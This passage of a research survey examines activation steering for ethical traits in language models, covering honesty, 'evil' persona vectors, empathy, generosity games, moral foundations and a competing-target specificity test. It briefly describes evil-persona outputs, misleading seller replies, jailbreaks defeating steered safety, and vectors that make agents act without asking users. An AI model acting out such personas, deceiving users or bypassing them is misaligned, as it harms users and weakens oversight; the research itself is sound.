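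Many people would call the remark about the flavour tactful and the one about incompetence needlessly cruel. The study labels the tactful one a lie of omission, and its measure doesn't account for whether the user wanted an honest opinion. Someone about to open a bakery probably wants one, but a friend who baked for fun may not. Huan and colleagues acknowledge that some white lies may be socially necessary, but they didn't test whether a steered model could tell when a white lie is necessary.

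Their simulated sales conversations test more directly for misleading truths. A model played the seller over three rounds of questions, and the researchers labelled misleading but technically true remarks as mild lies. In the helmet conversation, the unsteered seller assured the customer that "only a tiny fraction" of cyclists had any issues. The steered seller warned about severe allergic reactions in its first answer, and steering raised the honesty score from 4 to 7 out of 10. So a vector built from plain truths and falsehoods apparently also reduced a subtler kind of deception, at least in this conversation.

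But the helmet also had a faulty fastener, with a failure rate above 30%, and neither version of the seller mentioned it. The customer had asked only about allergies, so leaving this out did not make either answer false. Still, anyone buying a helmet would want to know that it might come undone, and an honest seller would volunteer this. The steered seller also named the plastics in the helmet, although the product description did not list its materials.

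All these studies mainly measure conduct, since they score what the model tells someone or hides from them. This is better than counting how often a model mentions honesty, but it doesn't measure whether steering changes which acts the model judges dishonest. A researcher could test this by asking the model, with and without the vector, whether the unsteered seller's remark about a tiny fraction was dishonest. Steering might make the model more candid without changing its answer, or it might make the model condemn tactful silence as lying.

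To test whether a model can identify when it owes someone the truth, researchers would need pairs of cases in which the same disclosure is right in one and wrong in the other. For example, a patient and a curious neighbour might each ask a nurse about the patient's test results. An honest nurse tells the patient but not the neighbour. As with courage, a fixed vector gives the same push in both cases, though later layers may process it differently. Steering only below a boundary doesn't obviously solve the problem either. Herbster and colleagues drew their boundary between reporting a failure and deflecting questions about it, so a nurse who politely refuses to discuss a patient may fall on the same side as an engineer who hides a security hole.

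## What has steering for cruelty, compassion and courage achieved?

Researchers have worked less on steering for other virtues and vices than on steering for honesty. Nobody seems to have published a test of how a vector called "cruelty" affects a model's conduct or judgement, but several groups have steered for evil or selfishness, and others for empathy and generosity. Few have tried to steer for courage.

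### Building an "evil" vector

The best-known method is persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions introduced in 2025. It automates difference of means for character traits, so that a researcher only has to supply the trait's name and a short description. An article about the work, *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, explains the steps:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions, such as how people should treat animals.
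2. The model under study, Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, answers each question ten times under each instruction.
3. The researchers take the difference of means between replies that show the trait and replies that don't.

Asked about animals, the evil persona replied that "They should suffer and die", while the other recommended kindness.

Chen and colleagues used the vector to monitor a model as well as to steer it. They compared the vector with the model's activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The more closely the two matched, the more evil GPT-4.1-mini tended to rate the reply. Subtracting the vector during generation made replies less evil but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

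Adding the vector while fine-tuning the model on harmful data worked better. The fine-tuned model showed less of the evil trait, without the loss on MMLU. When the vector already pushes the model toward evil during training, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters less in that direction. The vector also helped predict which training data would make a model more evil.

These scores don't distinguish approving of cruelty from acting cruelly. The judge could give a high evil score to a reply that says animals should suffer, and also to one that insults the user.

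### Cruelty or general badness?

The description Chen and colleagues supplied begins by calling evil "behavior that reflects clear, harmful intent toward others". This is thicker than *bad*, since breaking a promise can be bad without any intent to harm. It also differs from *cruel*. Someone who sabotages a rival's business intends harm but may not be cruel, and someone who leaves a dog in a hot car because they can't be bothered to go back is cruel without intending harm. Elstein and Hurka's analysis covers the case of the dog because it includes indifference to an evil as well as the desire for it.

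Later papers use a longer definition. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), evil means "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans" out of malice, with deception and cruelty as tools. This is closer to cruelty, but taken literally it leaves out cruelty to animals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same definition in prompts for short stories, including one about a person who responds to betrayal with malice, though writing such a story isn't evil conduct.

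An evil AI differs from a helpful one in much more than cruelty. For example, it no longer sounds like an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to build vectors for 240 traits in three open models. The vectors varied most along a direction running from traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" to traits such as "flippant" and "bitter". They interpret this direction as similarity to the model's default persona. In two of the models, "generous" was among the traits closest to that persona. Pushing a model far from the default often made its style mystical and theatrical. Part of an evil vector's effect may therefore come from suppressing the assistant's usual manner, which would also help a model play characters who aren't evil.

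An older study suggests that general badness matters too. In *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) built vectors for 179 traits in Llama 3 8B and sorted them by similarity into 20 groups. "Sadistic" was grouped with "violent" and "torturous", but also with "greedy", "corrupt" and "lustful". Greedy people needn't enjoy anyone's suffering, so these traits seem to share badness more than cruelty. "Compassionate" was in a much tighter group, with "altruistic", "empathetic" and "sympathetic". Every trait had to go in some group, so one odd neighbour means little, but the mixture around "sadistic" is hard to explain by the traits' descriptive meaning alone.

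Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, had the same problem with workplace values. They first built a vector for each value by contrasting replies that upheld all the values relevant to a situation with replies that disregarded them all. The vectors for integrity, compliance and accountability were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. This is partly because the same pair of replies could be used for several values, but it also shows how easily contrasting good and bad behaviour produces nearly the same vector for different values.

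To fix this, they left a single value out of the instructions and kept only the pairs in which the reply stopped complying with that value. This reduced the overlap to between 0.09 and 0.45, but it did not give them independent control of each value. In two of the three models, combining only the vectors relevant to a situation led to slightly lower compliance than combining vectors without regard to which values were relevant. A judge checked whether each reply complied with the values at stake, so these scores measure conduct.

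The equivalent for cruelty would be to contrast cruel replies with replies that are equally bad in some other way, such as attempts to swindle the user. Nobody seems to have built an evil vector this way.

### Sounding compassionate

Research on compassion has mostly measured empathy in written replies. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided empathy into three parts: reacting with warmth, showing that one understands what the person is going through, and asking about it. For each part, they built a difference-of-means vector from 100 online support-forum replies that showed it and 100 that didn't, then used the vector to steer three open models. A classifier trained on human ratings scored the models' replies to 200 posts on a scale from 0 to 2.

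Every vector raised the score for its own part of empathy, but often lowered the score for another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for asking questions raised that score by 0.57 and lowered the score for warmth by 0.225. Ha and colleagues suggest that the questions may take the place of expressions of sympathy. A compassionate friend also has to choose between asking and comforting, but does so according to what the other person needs, and the classifier doesn't measure whether the model's choice fits that need.

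Understanding someone's feelings isn't unique to compassion, since a bully can use the same understanding to hurt them. Of the three parts, warmth is the closest to compassion, but it's also the easiest to fake.

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, compared the effect of steering for warmth with how much warmer the models' replies were to emotional messages than to neutral ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, this gap was 1.10 points on the same scale from 0 to 2, and adding the warmth vector raised the score by 0.29, or about 26% of the gap. The figure was only 8% in Llama 3.1 8B and 4% in Gemma 2 9B, even though the vectors separated warm replies from cold ones in all three models. These models were already warm towards upset users, which left less room for improvement than in Herbster and colleagues' experiment, where the models were instructed to be dismissive.

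It is also unclear whether people would notice the change. Jisun asked six volunteers to compare replies, but they did little better than chance even on practice pairs written to differ in warmth, so their answers about the steered replies couldn't settle the question. Juan Cadile, who steered other models for empathy, wrote in an online comment that "detection works really well, steering is messier". One model without safety training became incoherent when Cadile tried to remove its empathy.

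All this work measures conduct only as far as it shows in a reply's wording. A model could say how sorry it was to hear about a diagnosis, give dangerous advice about the treatment, and still score well for warmth.

### Giving money away

Generosity is easier to measure because researchers can count the money. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5 7B by the persona method and added it while the model played. The average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. The model also talked more about kindness and less about "utility" when explaining its choices.

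They used the same method to build a forgiveness vector and tested it in games where the other player had already wronged the model. A judge rated the steered replies as more forgiving. But in a game where the model decided how much money to entrust to someone who had betrayed it before, it entrusted less as the steering grew stronger. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent about $30, while the unsteered model was more inclined to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and take the chance. The cautious reply may be the wiser kind of forgiveness, but scoring only the wording would have missed the change in conduct.

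Subtracting the altruism vector didn't reliably make the model selfish. Strong negative steering even raised the model's offers in two games, which suggests that selfishness isn't just the opposite direction from altruism.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found similar effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a vector made from sparse autoencoder features. They chose features whose activity differed depending on whether the model was told to be generous or selfish. The vector also changed the model's behaviour in games that weren't used to build it. In one, where the model could invest in another player for a possible return, steering raised the average investment from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%. Steering hardly affected the numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles used as a control, so the vector doesn't simply make the model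 say bigger numbers.

The vector may represent fairness rather than generosity, though. With no instruction about character, the model gave away 46.4% of its money. Told to be generous, it gave 49.1%, and told to be selfish, 22.1%. The contrast was therefore mostly between selfishness and a nearly equal split, and positive steering produced equal splits. Steering also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Demanding a larger share in this way seems more consistent with fairness than with generosity.

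Generosity also depends on how much the money matters to the giver and the recipient. Giving a millionaire half of one's rent money is more foolish than generous, just as running into a fire to save a hat isn't courageous. The games leave this out because the recipient is an anonymous stranger.

### Moral foundations on a questionnaire

Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. Care is closest to cruelty and compassion. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions for all five in 14 open models.

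The study uses about 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation, developed from an established set, and about 200 breaches of ordinary social norms for comparison. A Care scenario might describe someone kicking a dog, and a social norm scenario someone wearing pyjamas to the office. The difference of means between the two kinds gives a Care direction. Since people disapprove of both, much of the general disapproval should cancel out, though some may remain because kicking a dog is worse than wearing pyjamas to the office. This contrast is still better for studying a thick concept than evil against helpful.

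Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models that had not yet had assistant training, the directions modestly separated the labelled posts from comparison posts. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, measured at the layer where each was largest. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, even a gap of 0.71 means that a labelled post outscores a comparison post only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

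The models then rated their agreement with statements from a moral questionnaire while being steered. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, ratings for the target foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength.

That count shows how often ratings changed in a straight line as steering got stronger, not how much they changed. Yu and colleagues calculated each rating from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. If a model gives 60% to "4" and 40% to "5", its rating is 4.4. Steering that changes this to 55% and 45% raises the rating to 4.45, although the most likely answer is still "4". The slopes varied widely. In Mistral 7B, the slope was 0.13 before assistant training and 2.62 after it. The strongest push that left the models' general abilities intact was about a fifth as long as the activation itself, which would change Mistral's rating by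 roughly 0.03 points before assistant training and 0.5 points after it. Yu and colleagues also chose the layer for steering by how well the ratings responded, which makes straight lines more likely.

Even a large shift in the questionnaire answers would tell us little about how the model judges new cases. Someone can agree more strongly that it is important to care for people who suffer without changing their mind about whether a forgotten birthday is cruel. The statements already specify what is good or bad, so the model never has to work out whether a concept applies. The questionnaire therefore tests what the model professes to value, which is a kind of approval, but not how it classifies cases. A model that had come to agree with everything would also pass, because the count of 68 covers only statements about the target foundation. General agreement probably isn't the whole explanation,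 since the steering also shifted answers about politics in the direction psychologists would predict, with Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity going together with conservatism.

Other studies also rely on questionnaires. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered a model towards "dark triad" traits, such as Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), and asked it to answer each item of a personality questionnaire with a single digit from 1 to 5. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) built a vector from one pair of prompts, meant to promote loyalty when added and betrayal when subtracted. However, a questionnaire doesn't put the model in a situation where it could betray someone, and a person who gives loyalty a low rating may just believe in treating everyone alike.

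Yu and colleagues also looked for sparse autoencoder features that aligned with each foundation. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, the features for Care formed separate clusters for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering with the ten best features for a foundation moved the questionnaire ratings more than steering with the original direction did.

This divides something like cruelty more finely than any of the persona studies do, and it would help distinguish a kick from an insult. But it divides cruelty by the kind of harm, not into a description and an evaluation. The method was unlikely to find a separate feature for badness, because the comparison with other bad behaviour had already removed much of it. Neither cluster obviously covers Putnam's example of the young person whose talent goes to waste without any pain.

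### Virtue and vice in English and Chinese

*The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used the same five foundations but contrasted virtue with vice, in both English and Chinese. Each pair of sentences begins the same way. At an animal shelter, for instance, the speaker shows either compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals' needs. Averaging over such pairs gives a "moral vector" for each foundation.

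This contrast keeps the evaluation that Yu and colleagues' contrast mostly removed. It also includes the moral words themselves, because every sentence contains one from a dictionary of moral vocabulary, such as "compassion" or "apathy". The vice here is indifference, so we may not learn much from the vector about people who enjoy hurting animals.

Before steering, Hu and colleagues tested whether the two languages share a representation. They trained a probe for each virtue and vice in one language, tried it in the other, and measured the difference:

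δ = accuracy from English to Chinese − accuracy from Chinese to English

For Care, δ was about −0.28, so the Chinese probe worked much better on English than the English probe did on Chinese. The paper suggests that the Chinese concept of *ren*, or benevolence, includes English "care" and is broader. For the virtues of Sanctity, the difference was about as large in the other direction. Cultural differences could explain these results, but the two dictionaries might also differ in how varied their words are, and a probe trained on more varied examples would transfer better whatever the culture. The results still suggest that some of what the vectors capture isn't tied to the vocabulary of one language.

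To test the vectors, they first checked whether adding one made the activation look more virtuous to a probe. It would be surprising if it didn't, since the vectors and the probes come from the same sentences. The more useful test scored conduct. Hu and colleagues steered models that faced harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past safety training, and adjusted the strength for each foundation:

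strength = λ × max(0, p − τ)

Here p is a probe's estimate of the probability that the prompt involves the vice, τ is a threshold and λ sets the overall scale. With λ = 10 and τ = 0.5, a prompt with p = 0.8 gets a push of 3, while one with p = 0.4 gets none. The models complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than under standard defences.

Varying the push in this way partly solves the problem of giving the same push for the child and the hat. But the steering can then be only as accurate as the probe, which at its best layer identified the right one of ten virtues and vices 65.6% of the time. Refusing to help with a crime also isn't the same as compassion, since a model could refuse coldly, or only because it has learned to avoid the subject.

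### Steering how much context matters

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, come closest to testing judgement on new cases. They gave models dilemmas in which someone must break a moral rule to prevent harm, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and then changed one detail. The new version spelled out the benefits, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers with the model's own family. Nearly all 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to the benefits, whereas 132 human participants responded most to the family tie.

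Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control this sensitivity in Llama 3.1 8B. To build steering vectors, they subtracted the activation for each original dilemma from the activation for its altered version and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. On 32 dilemmas they had not used to build the vectors, adding a vector increased the effect of the altered detail and subtracting it reduced that effect. At full strength, adding the vector increased the effect more than telling the model to pay attention to the detail did. Steering lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

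However, the vector may control willingness to break rules instead of sensitivity to context. The averaging left out dilemmas where the new detail made the model more cautious, so every example included favoured breaking the rule. Suppose a model would kill the gang leader 30% of the time to save strangers and 42% of the time to save its family. If steering only removed the effect of the family tie, both figures would be 30%. But strong negative steering pushed the average effect below zero, as if the model would now kill the leader only 25% of the time to save its family, compared with 30% for strangers. A general push towards obeying rules would be expected to produce this reversal.

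The test also measures which action the model chooses, not whether it would call killing the leader cruel or refusing to cowardly. It therefore tests a verdict about what to do, rather than which acts a thick concept applies to.

### Courage

No published study seems to have steered a model towards courage and tested its behaviour or judgements. Lindsey injected a vector for the word "courage", but only to see whether the model could detect and name it. Cadile mentions justice and temperance as possible subjects for future probes, but not courage.

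The trait closest to courage that Allbert and colleagues included is "bold". Its vector fell into a group with "determined" and "resilient", but also with "deceptive", "dishonest" and "manipulative". This suggests that using boldness as a stand-in for courage could make a model more deceptive and manipulative as well as more determined.

*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) measures virtues without steering. Models rank possible responses to dilemmas, such as acting at once or prudently waiting, and the rankings are turned into a profile of five virtues inspired by Aristotle. Researchers could compare a model's profile with and without a courage vector. This would be better than asking it whether courage is important, because the model would have to respond to the details of a case. But a ranking of actions doesn't show which ones the model would classify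 as courageous or reckless, so researchers would need to ask that too.

The persona method would need different questions for courage. A question about the treatment of animals lets a model sound evil but gives it little chance to be brave, because nothing is at stake. It isn't obvious what a chatbot could risk in any conversation. The closest equivalent may be telling an angry user something unwelcome, or sticking to a correct answer under pressure. To distinguish courage from stubbornness, researchers would also need cases where the user's objection is right and the model should back down.

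## Does a vector named after an ethical concept control that concept?

Suppose adding a courage vector to a model makes it take more worthwhile risks. The vector may represent courage, or it may represent boldness, in which case the model will take more foolish risks too. Similarly, the generosity vector may have represented fairness, and the evil vectors may have represented badness in general. To show that a vector controls courage, a researcher has to show specificity, meaning that the vector changes courage more than it changes related concepts.

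### Why beating a random vector isn't enough

Researchers usually compare a steered model with the same model unsteered to check that the vector has an effect. Sometimes they also compare it with a model steered by a random vector of the same length, to check that the effect depends on the vector's direction. But a random direction has almost nothing to do with boldness or courage, so a vector for boldness alone would easily beat it on a test of courage.

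Few studies have tested whether steering one concept also affects related concepts. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reviewed twelve steering methods and benchmarks. Most of the original papers tested whether the steered model still wrote fluently or did well on general exams, but only two tested behaviour closely related to the target, one of them only partly.

### The competing-target test

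Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun proposed a better comparison in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (October 2026). They compare each vector with one built the same way for a rival concept, and score every reply for both concepts.

The experiment used two moral theories, Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception uses the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. The scores therefore had to reflect the reasons in a reply, not just its verdict.

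Xu and Sun built the vectors by giving 64 moral dilemmas to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. They presented each dilemma with a neutral instruction to decide and explain why, then with an instruction that defined one of the theories and told the model to apply it. The vector for that theory was the average difference between the activations at the end of the two prompts, at layer 20 of 32. They also computed vectors from the same activations in two other ways.

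They then steered each model on eight new dilemmas. A larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: whether it used the theory's standard, applied that standard to the dilemma, and based its conclusion on it. Merely naming the theory earned no points. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1.

Write Y_K for the Kantian score, Y_U for the utilitarian score, and v_K and v_U for the two vectors. The specificity of the pair is

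½ × [(Y_K with v_K − Y_K with v_U) + (Y_U with v_U − Y_U with v_K)]

Suppose both vectors only encourage moral reasoning in general, but the Kantian vector is stronger. It raises both scores by 0.10, while the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.04. The Kantian vector seems to work when compared with a random vector that changes neither score, because it raises the Kantian score. In the formula, the first bracket is 0.06 and the second is −0.06, so their average, the specificity, is zero. Averaging keeps the Kantian vector's greater strength from being mistaken for a specifically Kantian effect.

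Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on one of the three criteria. Finding no difference might only mean that they used too few dilemmas, so they calculated the highest specificity plausibly consistent with the data and checked whether it was below 1/12.

Naming a theory in the prompt raised its score by 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model, compared with naming its rival. The two vectors, however, had nearly the same effect. The upper limit on the difference between their effects was at most 0.05 for all three methods of building them, at both strengths tested. The main method gave the same result on 24 further dilemmas.

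In one of the original eight dilemmas, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy because falsifying evidence is dishonest and could harm an innocent student. This answer scored 0.83 for both Kantianism and utilitarianism. When OLMo was told to reason as a Kantian, its answer cited universal laws and the student's dignity, and scored 1 for Kantianism and 0 for utilitarianism. With either vector, the answer barely changed from the one without steering, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

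The vectors did little better with stronger pushes. The original pushes may have been too weak, since even the stronger one was only a sixth to a half as long as the average difference between the prompts. In Qwen, 31% of the replies under the two vectors were identical word for word at the higher of these strengths, and many of these also matched the unsteered reply. But when Xu and Sun used the full average difference, or twice that, the pair exceeded 1/12 only in OLMo. There the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it more.

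### What the two vectors share

We can split the two vectors into a part they share and a part that separates them:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

The shared component is s = (v_K + v_U)/2, and the specific component is d = (v_K − v_U)/2. If v_K = (4, 1) and v_U = (4, −1), then s = (4, 0) and d = (0, 1). Adding either vector moves the activation 4 units in the shared direction and only 1 unit towards that vector's own theory. The squared length of v_K is 16 + 1 = 17, and the specific component accounts for 1/17 of it, or about 6%.

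The real vectors were much like this, with 5–8% of their squared length in the specific component. That share follows from the cosine similarity c between two vectors of equal length:

specific share = (1 − c)/2

The cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.85 to 0.90. The component specific to each vector accounts for 6% of its squared length, which makes it about a quarter as long as the whole vector, but the shared component is about four times as long as the specific one.

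The shared component seems to represent a request to apply some framework. It pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference produced by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and much less towards the difference produced by adding an irrelevant paragraph. Three other moral theories also shared it. Instructions to take an economic or legal perspective had a similar shared component, so it isn't particular to ethics.

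An obvious remedy is to discard s and steer along d alone. At its natural strength, d recovered only about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random vector with the same length as the full framework vectors. At greater strengths, d recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the effect before the replies became noticeably less coherent or accurate, while random vectors of comparable length recovered at most an eighth. So d separates the theories, but steering along it has a weak effect compared with a one-sentence instruction.

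Steering did better with tone. Xu and Sun built vectors for optimism and pessimism in the same way, and the cosine between the vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5. If the two vectors were equally long, the specific component would make up 25–40% of the squared length under the formula. The table shows how far each method separated its two targets on the original eight dilemmas. "Twice natural strength" means twice the average difference between the prompts.

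| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the theory in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Theory vectors, twice natural strength | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Asking for the tone in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural strength | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The tone vectors exceeded 1/12 in every model, and each moved the replies towards its own tone. This makes it unlikely that the theory vectors failed because the test is impossible to pass.

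### How far does the result reach?

The models were small, and even with the extra dilemmas there were only 32 situations, all in English. No human raters checked the scores. When Claude Opus 4.6 rescored some of the replies, its Kantian scores correlated with the original ones at only 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian scores. If the Kantian score is that noisy, it could hide a small difference between the vectors, but it could hardly hide one as large as the difference between the prompts. The second evaluator also put every configuration it rescored below 1/12. The similarity of the vectors doesn't depend on an evaluator.

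The result also doesn't concern thick concepts. Kantianism and utilitarianism are theories, and calling an argument Kantian neither praises nor condemns it. But building vectors for thick concepts in the same way raises the same problem. Contrasting cruel replies with ordinary ones changes several things at once, just as asking for a Kantian answer also asks for a theoretical one. The persona method's contrast between evil and helpful replies has this problem too.

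Researchers can't reliably predict a vector's specificity from its angles to other vectors. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found that vectors nearly at right angles can still have the same effect. Yap built vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and willingness to take risks, and measured how each affected all five. No vector had its largest effect on its own trait. The risk vector raised measured risk-taking by 0.40 standard deviations and measured autonomy by 1.29. All five vectors mainly made the model act without asking the user.

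Yap's measures are crude. The risk score, for example, is the share of the model's actions that run code or write files. Autonomy and deference both depend on whether the model asked the user anything, so one must fall when the other rises. Still, a low cosine between a courage vector and a recklessness vector wouldn't show that they have different effects.

Steering has separated other neighbouring traits more clearly. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for "nervous" changed the related trait "careless" only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. *Exploitation Without Deception* reports that steering towards dark triad traits made a model endorse more exploitation and aggression, but its answers to two questions about deceiving people stayed at 1, the lowest score. So we can't assume that every ethical vector is interchangeable with its neighbours, and each pair needs its own test.

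### Vectors that push the wrong way

A vector can also fail at the simpler task of moving its target in the right direction every time. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and opinions, and measured the effect on each question rather than only the average. On several sets, steering made the intended answer less likely for almost half of the questions.

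Part of the variation came from the format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the positions in the examples. The effect of a vector named after a trait can therefore depend on the letter beside the answer, which has nothing to do with the trait.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 behaviours. For each behaviour, they also built vectors from the same examples using seven kinds of prompt. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average. A name like "honesty vector" can therefore refer to more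 than one direction, even within one model.

Steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were far apart along the vector. The measure of this is

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two sets along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, then d′ = 4 and the sets barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ = 1 and they overlap a great deal. In a thesis on the same experiments, Braun proposes using such measures to diagnose unreliable steering.

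Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that d′ is also a good guide to which layer to steer. In multiple-choice tests, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the improvement available from searching 22 layers. Choosing layers this way also worked for longer replies. But the position of a reply's activation along the vector didn't consistently predict whether steering had succeeded on that reply.

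A high d′ does not show that a vector is specific to the concept it is named after. Cruel and kind replies may be far apart along a vector that represents general badness, and that vector may then reliably push every reply towards badness instead of cruelty. For courage, the failure to predict individual replies is a further problem, because people want a courage vector to work when someone takes a risk to save a child, but not a hat.

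Steering can also lose its specificity when the prompts change. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In most cases the models still refused harmful requests. The researchers then added jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safety training, to the harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score on these requests was 0.55 without steering and between 0.25 and 0.36 with it, depending on the steering method.

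A jailbreak makes the activation for a harmful request more similar to that of a harmless one, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also increases compliance with the disguised ones. One of the methods removed the part of the vector along a direction for proper refusal, but the score still fell by 0.25. A vector that distinguishes cruelty from rudeness in plain cases could fail in the same way when someone presents cruelty as a joke or as honest feedback.

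### Courage against recklessness, cruelty against rudeness

Nobody seems to have run the competing-target test on a pair of thick concepts. *Courageous* and *reckless* would be a natural first pair. The researcher would build a vector for each from the same situations, contrasting each with the same neutral instruction, and score every reply for both courage and recklessness. The researcher would first need to check that the scores differ between replies prompted for courage and replies prompted for recklessness, because otherwise the test would be useless.

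A test of conduct could use conversations in which some risks are worth taking and others are pointless. Telling an angry user that their plan would lose their savings may be worth the anger, but starting an argument over a misplaced comma is not. In the invented results below, both vectors would appear to work when compared with a random vector.

| Condition | Worthwhile risks taken | Pointless risks taken |
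|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40% | 10% |
| Courage vector | 70% | 35% |
| Recklessness vector | 68% | 38% |

The specificity is ½ × [(0.70 − 0.68) + (0.38 − 0.35)] = 0.025, well below 1/12. Both vectors make the model bolder, and the model is hardly any better at avoiding pointless risks with the vector named after courage than with the other one.

Courage and recklessness don't compete in quite the way that two moral theories do, because a reckless person may also run into a burning house for a child. So even an ideal recklessness vector could raise the share of worthwhile risks to 70%, just as an ideal courage vector would. The courage vector would leave pointless risks at 10%. If the recklessness vector raised them to 40%, the specificity would be ½ × (0 + 0.30) = 0.15, all from the pointless risks. Researchers should therefore report the two halves of the formula separately for this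 pair.

To test judgement, one could ask the model how courageous and how reckless it was to rescue the child, the manuscript, the hat, and the child who already had a ladder at the window. If the vectors just make the model say "yes" more often, comparing them should cancel most of that effect, provided it is about equally strong in both.

*Cruel* and *rude* are both criticisms but describe different things. If a user mentions that their brother forgot their birthday, "So what?" is rude but hardly cruel. A courteous reply saying that the brother has probably never liked them could be cruel. Human raters would need to score the replies for both qualities, since a judge model might label any unpleasant reply both cruel and rude.

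The two pairs test for different mistakes. If the courage and recklessness vectors were interchangeable, they would probably represent the description both concepts share (facing danger) and little of the evaluation. If the cruelty and rudeness vectors were interchangeable, they might represent only a general badness or hostility. A method could pass one test and fail the other, so separating cruelty from rudeness wouldn't show that it can handle courage.

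A larger design could vary description and evaluation independently. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) did something similar with moral questions, independently varying whether a question appealed to a rule or to consequences and whether the act was acceptable. In Qwen2.5 7B, this gave one direction that correlated at 0.90 with the kind of question and 0.03 with the verdict, and another with the reverse pattern. For danger, the four words could be *courageous*, *reckless*, *prudent* and *cowardly*. One direction would separate facing danger from avoiding it, and the other would separate praise from criticism. This design would also test whether the differences between such words are parallel, as the additive model predicts.

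Shi's results also show that random vectors can have a sizeable effect. At one strength, two of them shifted the model's answers by 0.78 and 0.64, compared with 1.72 for the real vector. On 32 newly worded questions, a probe for the kind of question was right only 59% of the time, while a simple list of keywords was right 75% of the time. A test of thick concepts would therefore need new wordings as well as new cases, so that a vector can't succeed by responding to words like "danger" and "hero".

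### Would prompting or training do better?

For the two moral theories, prompting clearly did better than steering, as it did on AxBench. Xu and Sun found a possible reason. They took the model's state at the last word of a prompt that asked for a theory and copied it, at every layer, into the same position in a neutral prompt. This reproduced the model's probabilities for the next word, but hardly any of the effect on the rest of the reply. A model can attend to an instruction as it writes each word, and copying the state at one position apparently doesn't replace that.

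An instruction also lets a capable model respond differently to the child and the hat. But a user may be able to persuade the model to ignore the instruction, and prompting isn't perfectly specific either.

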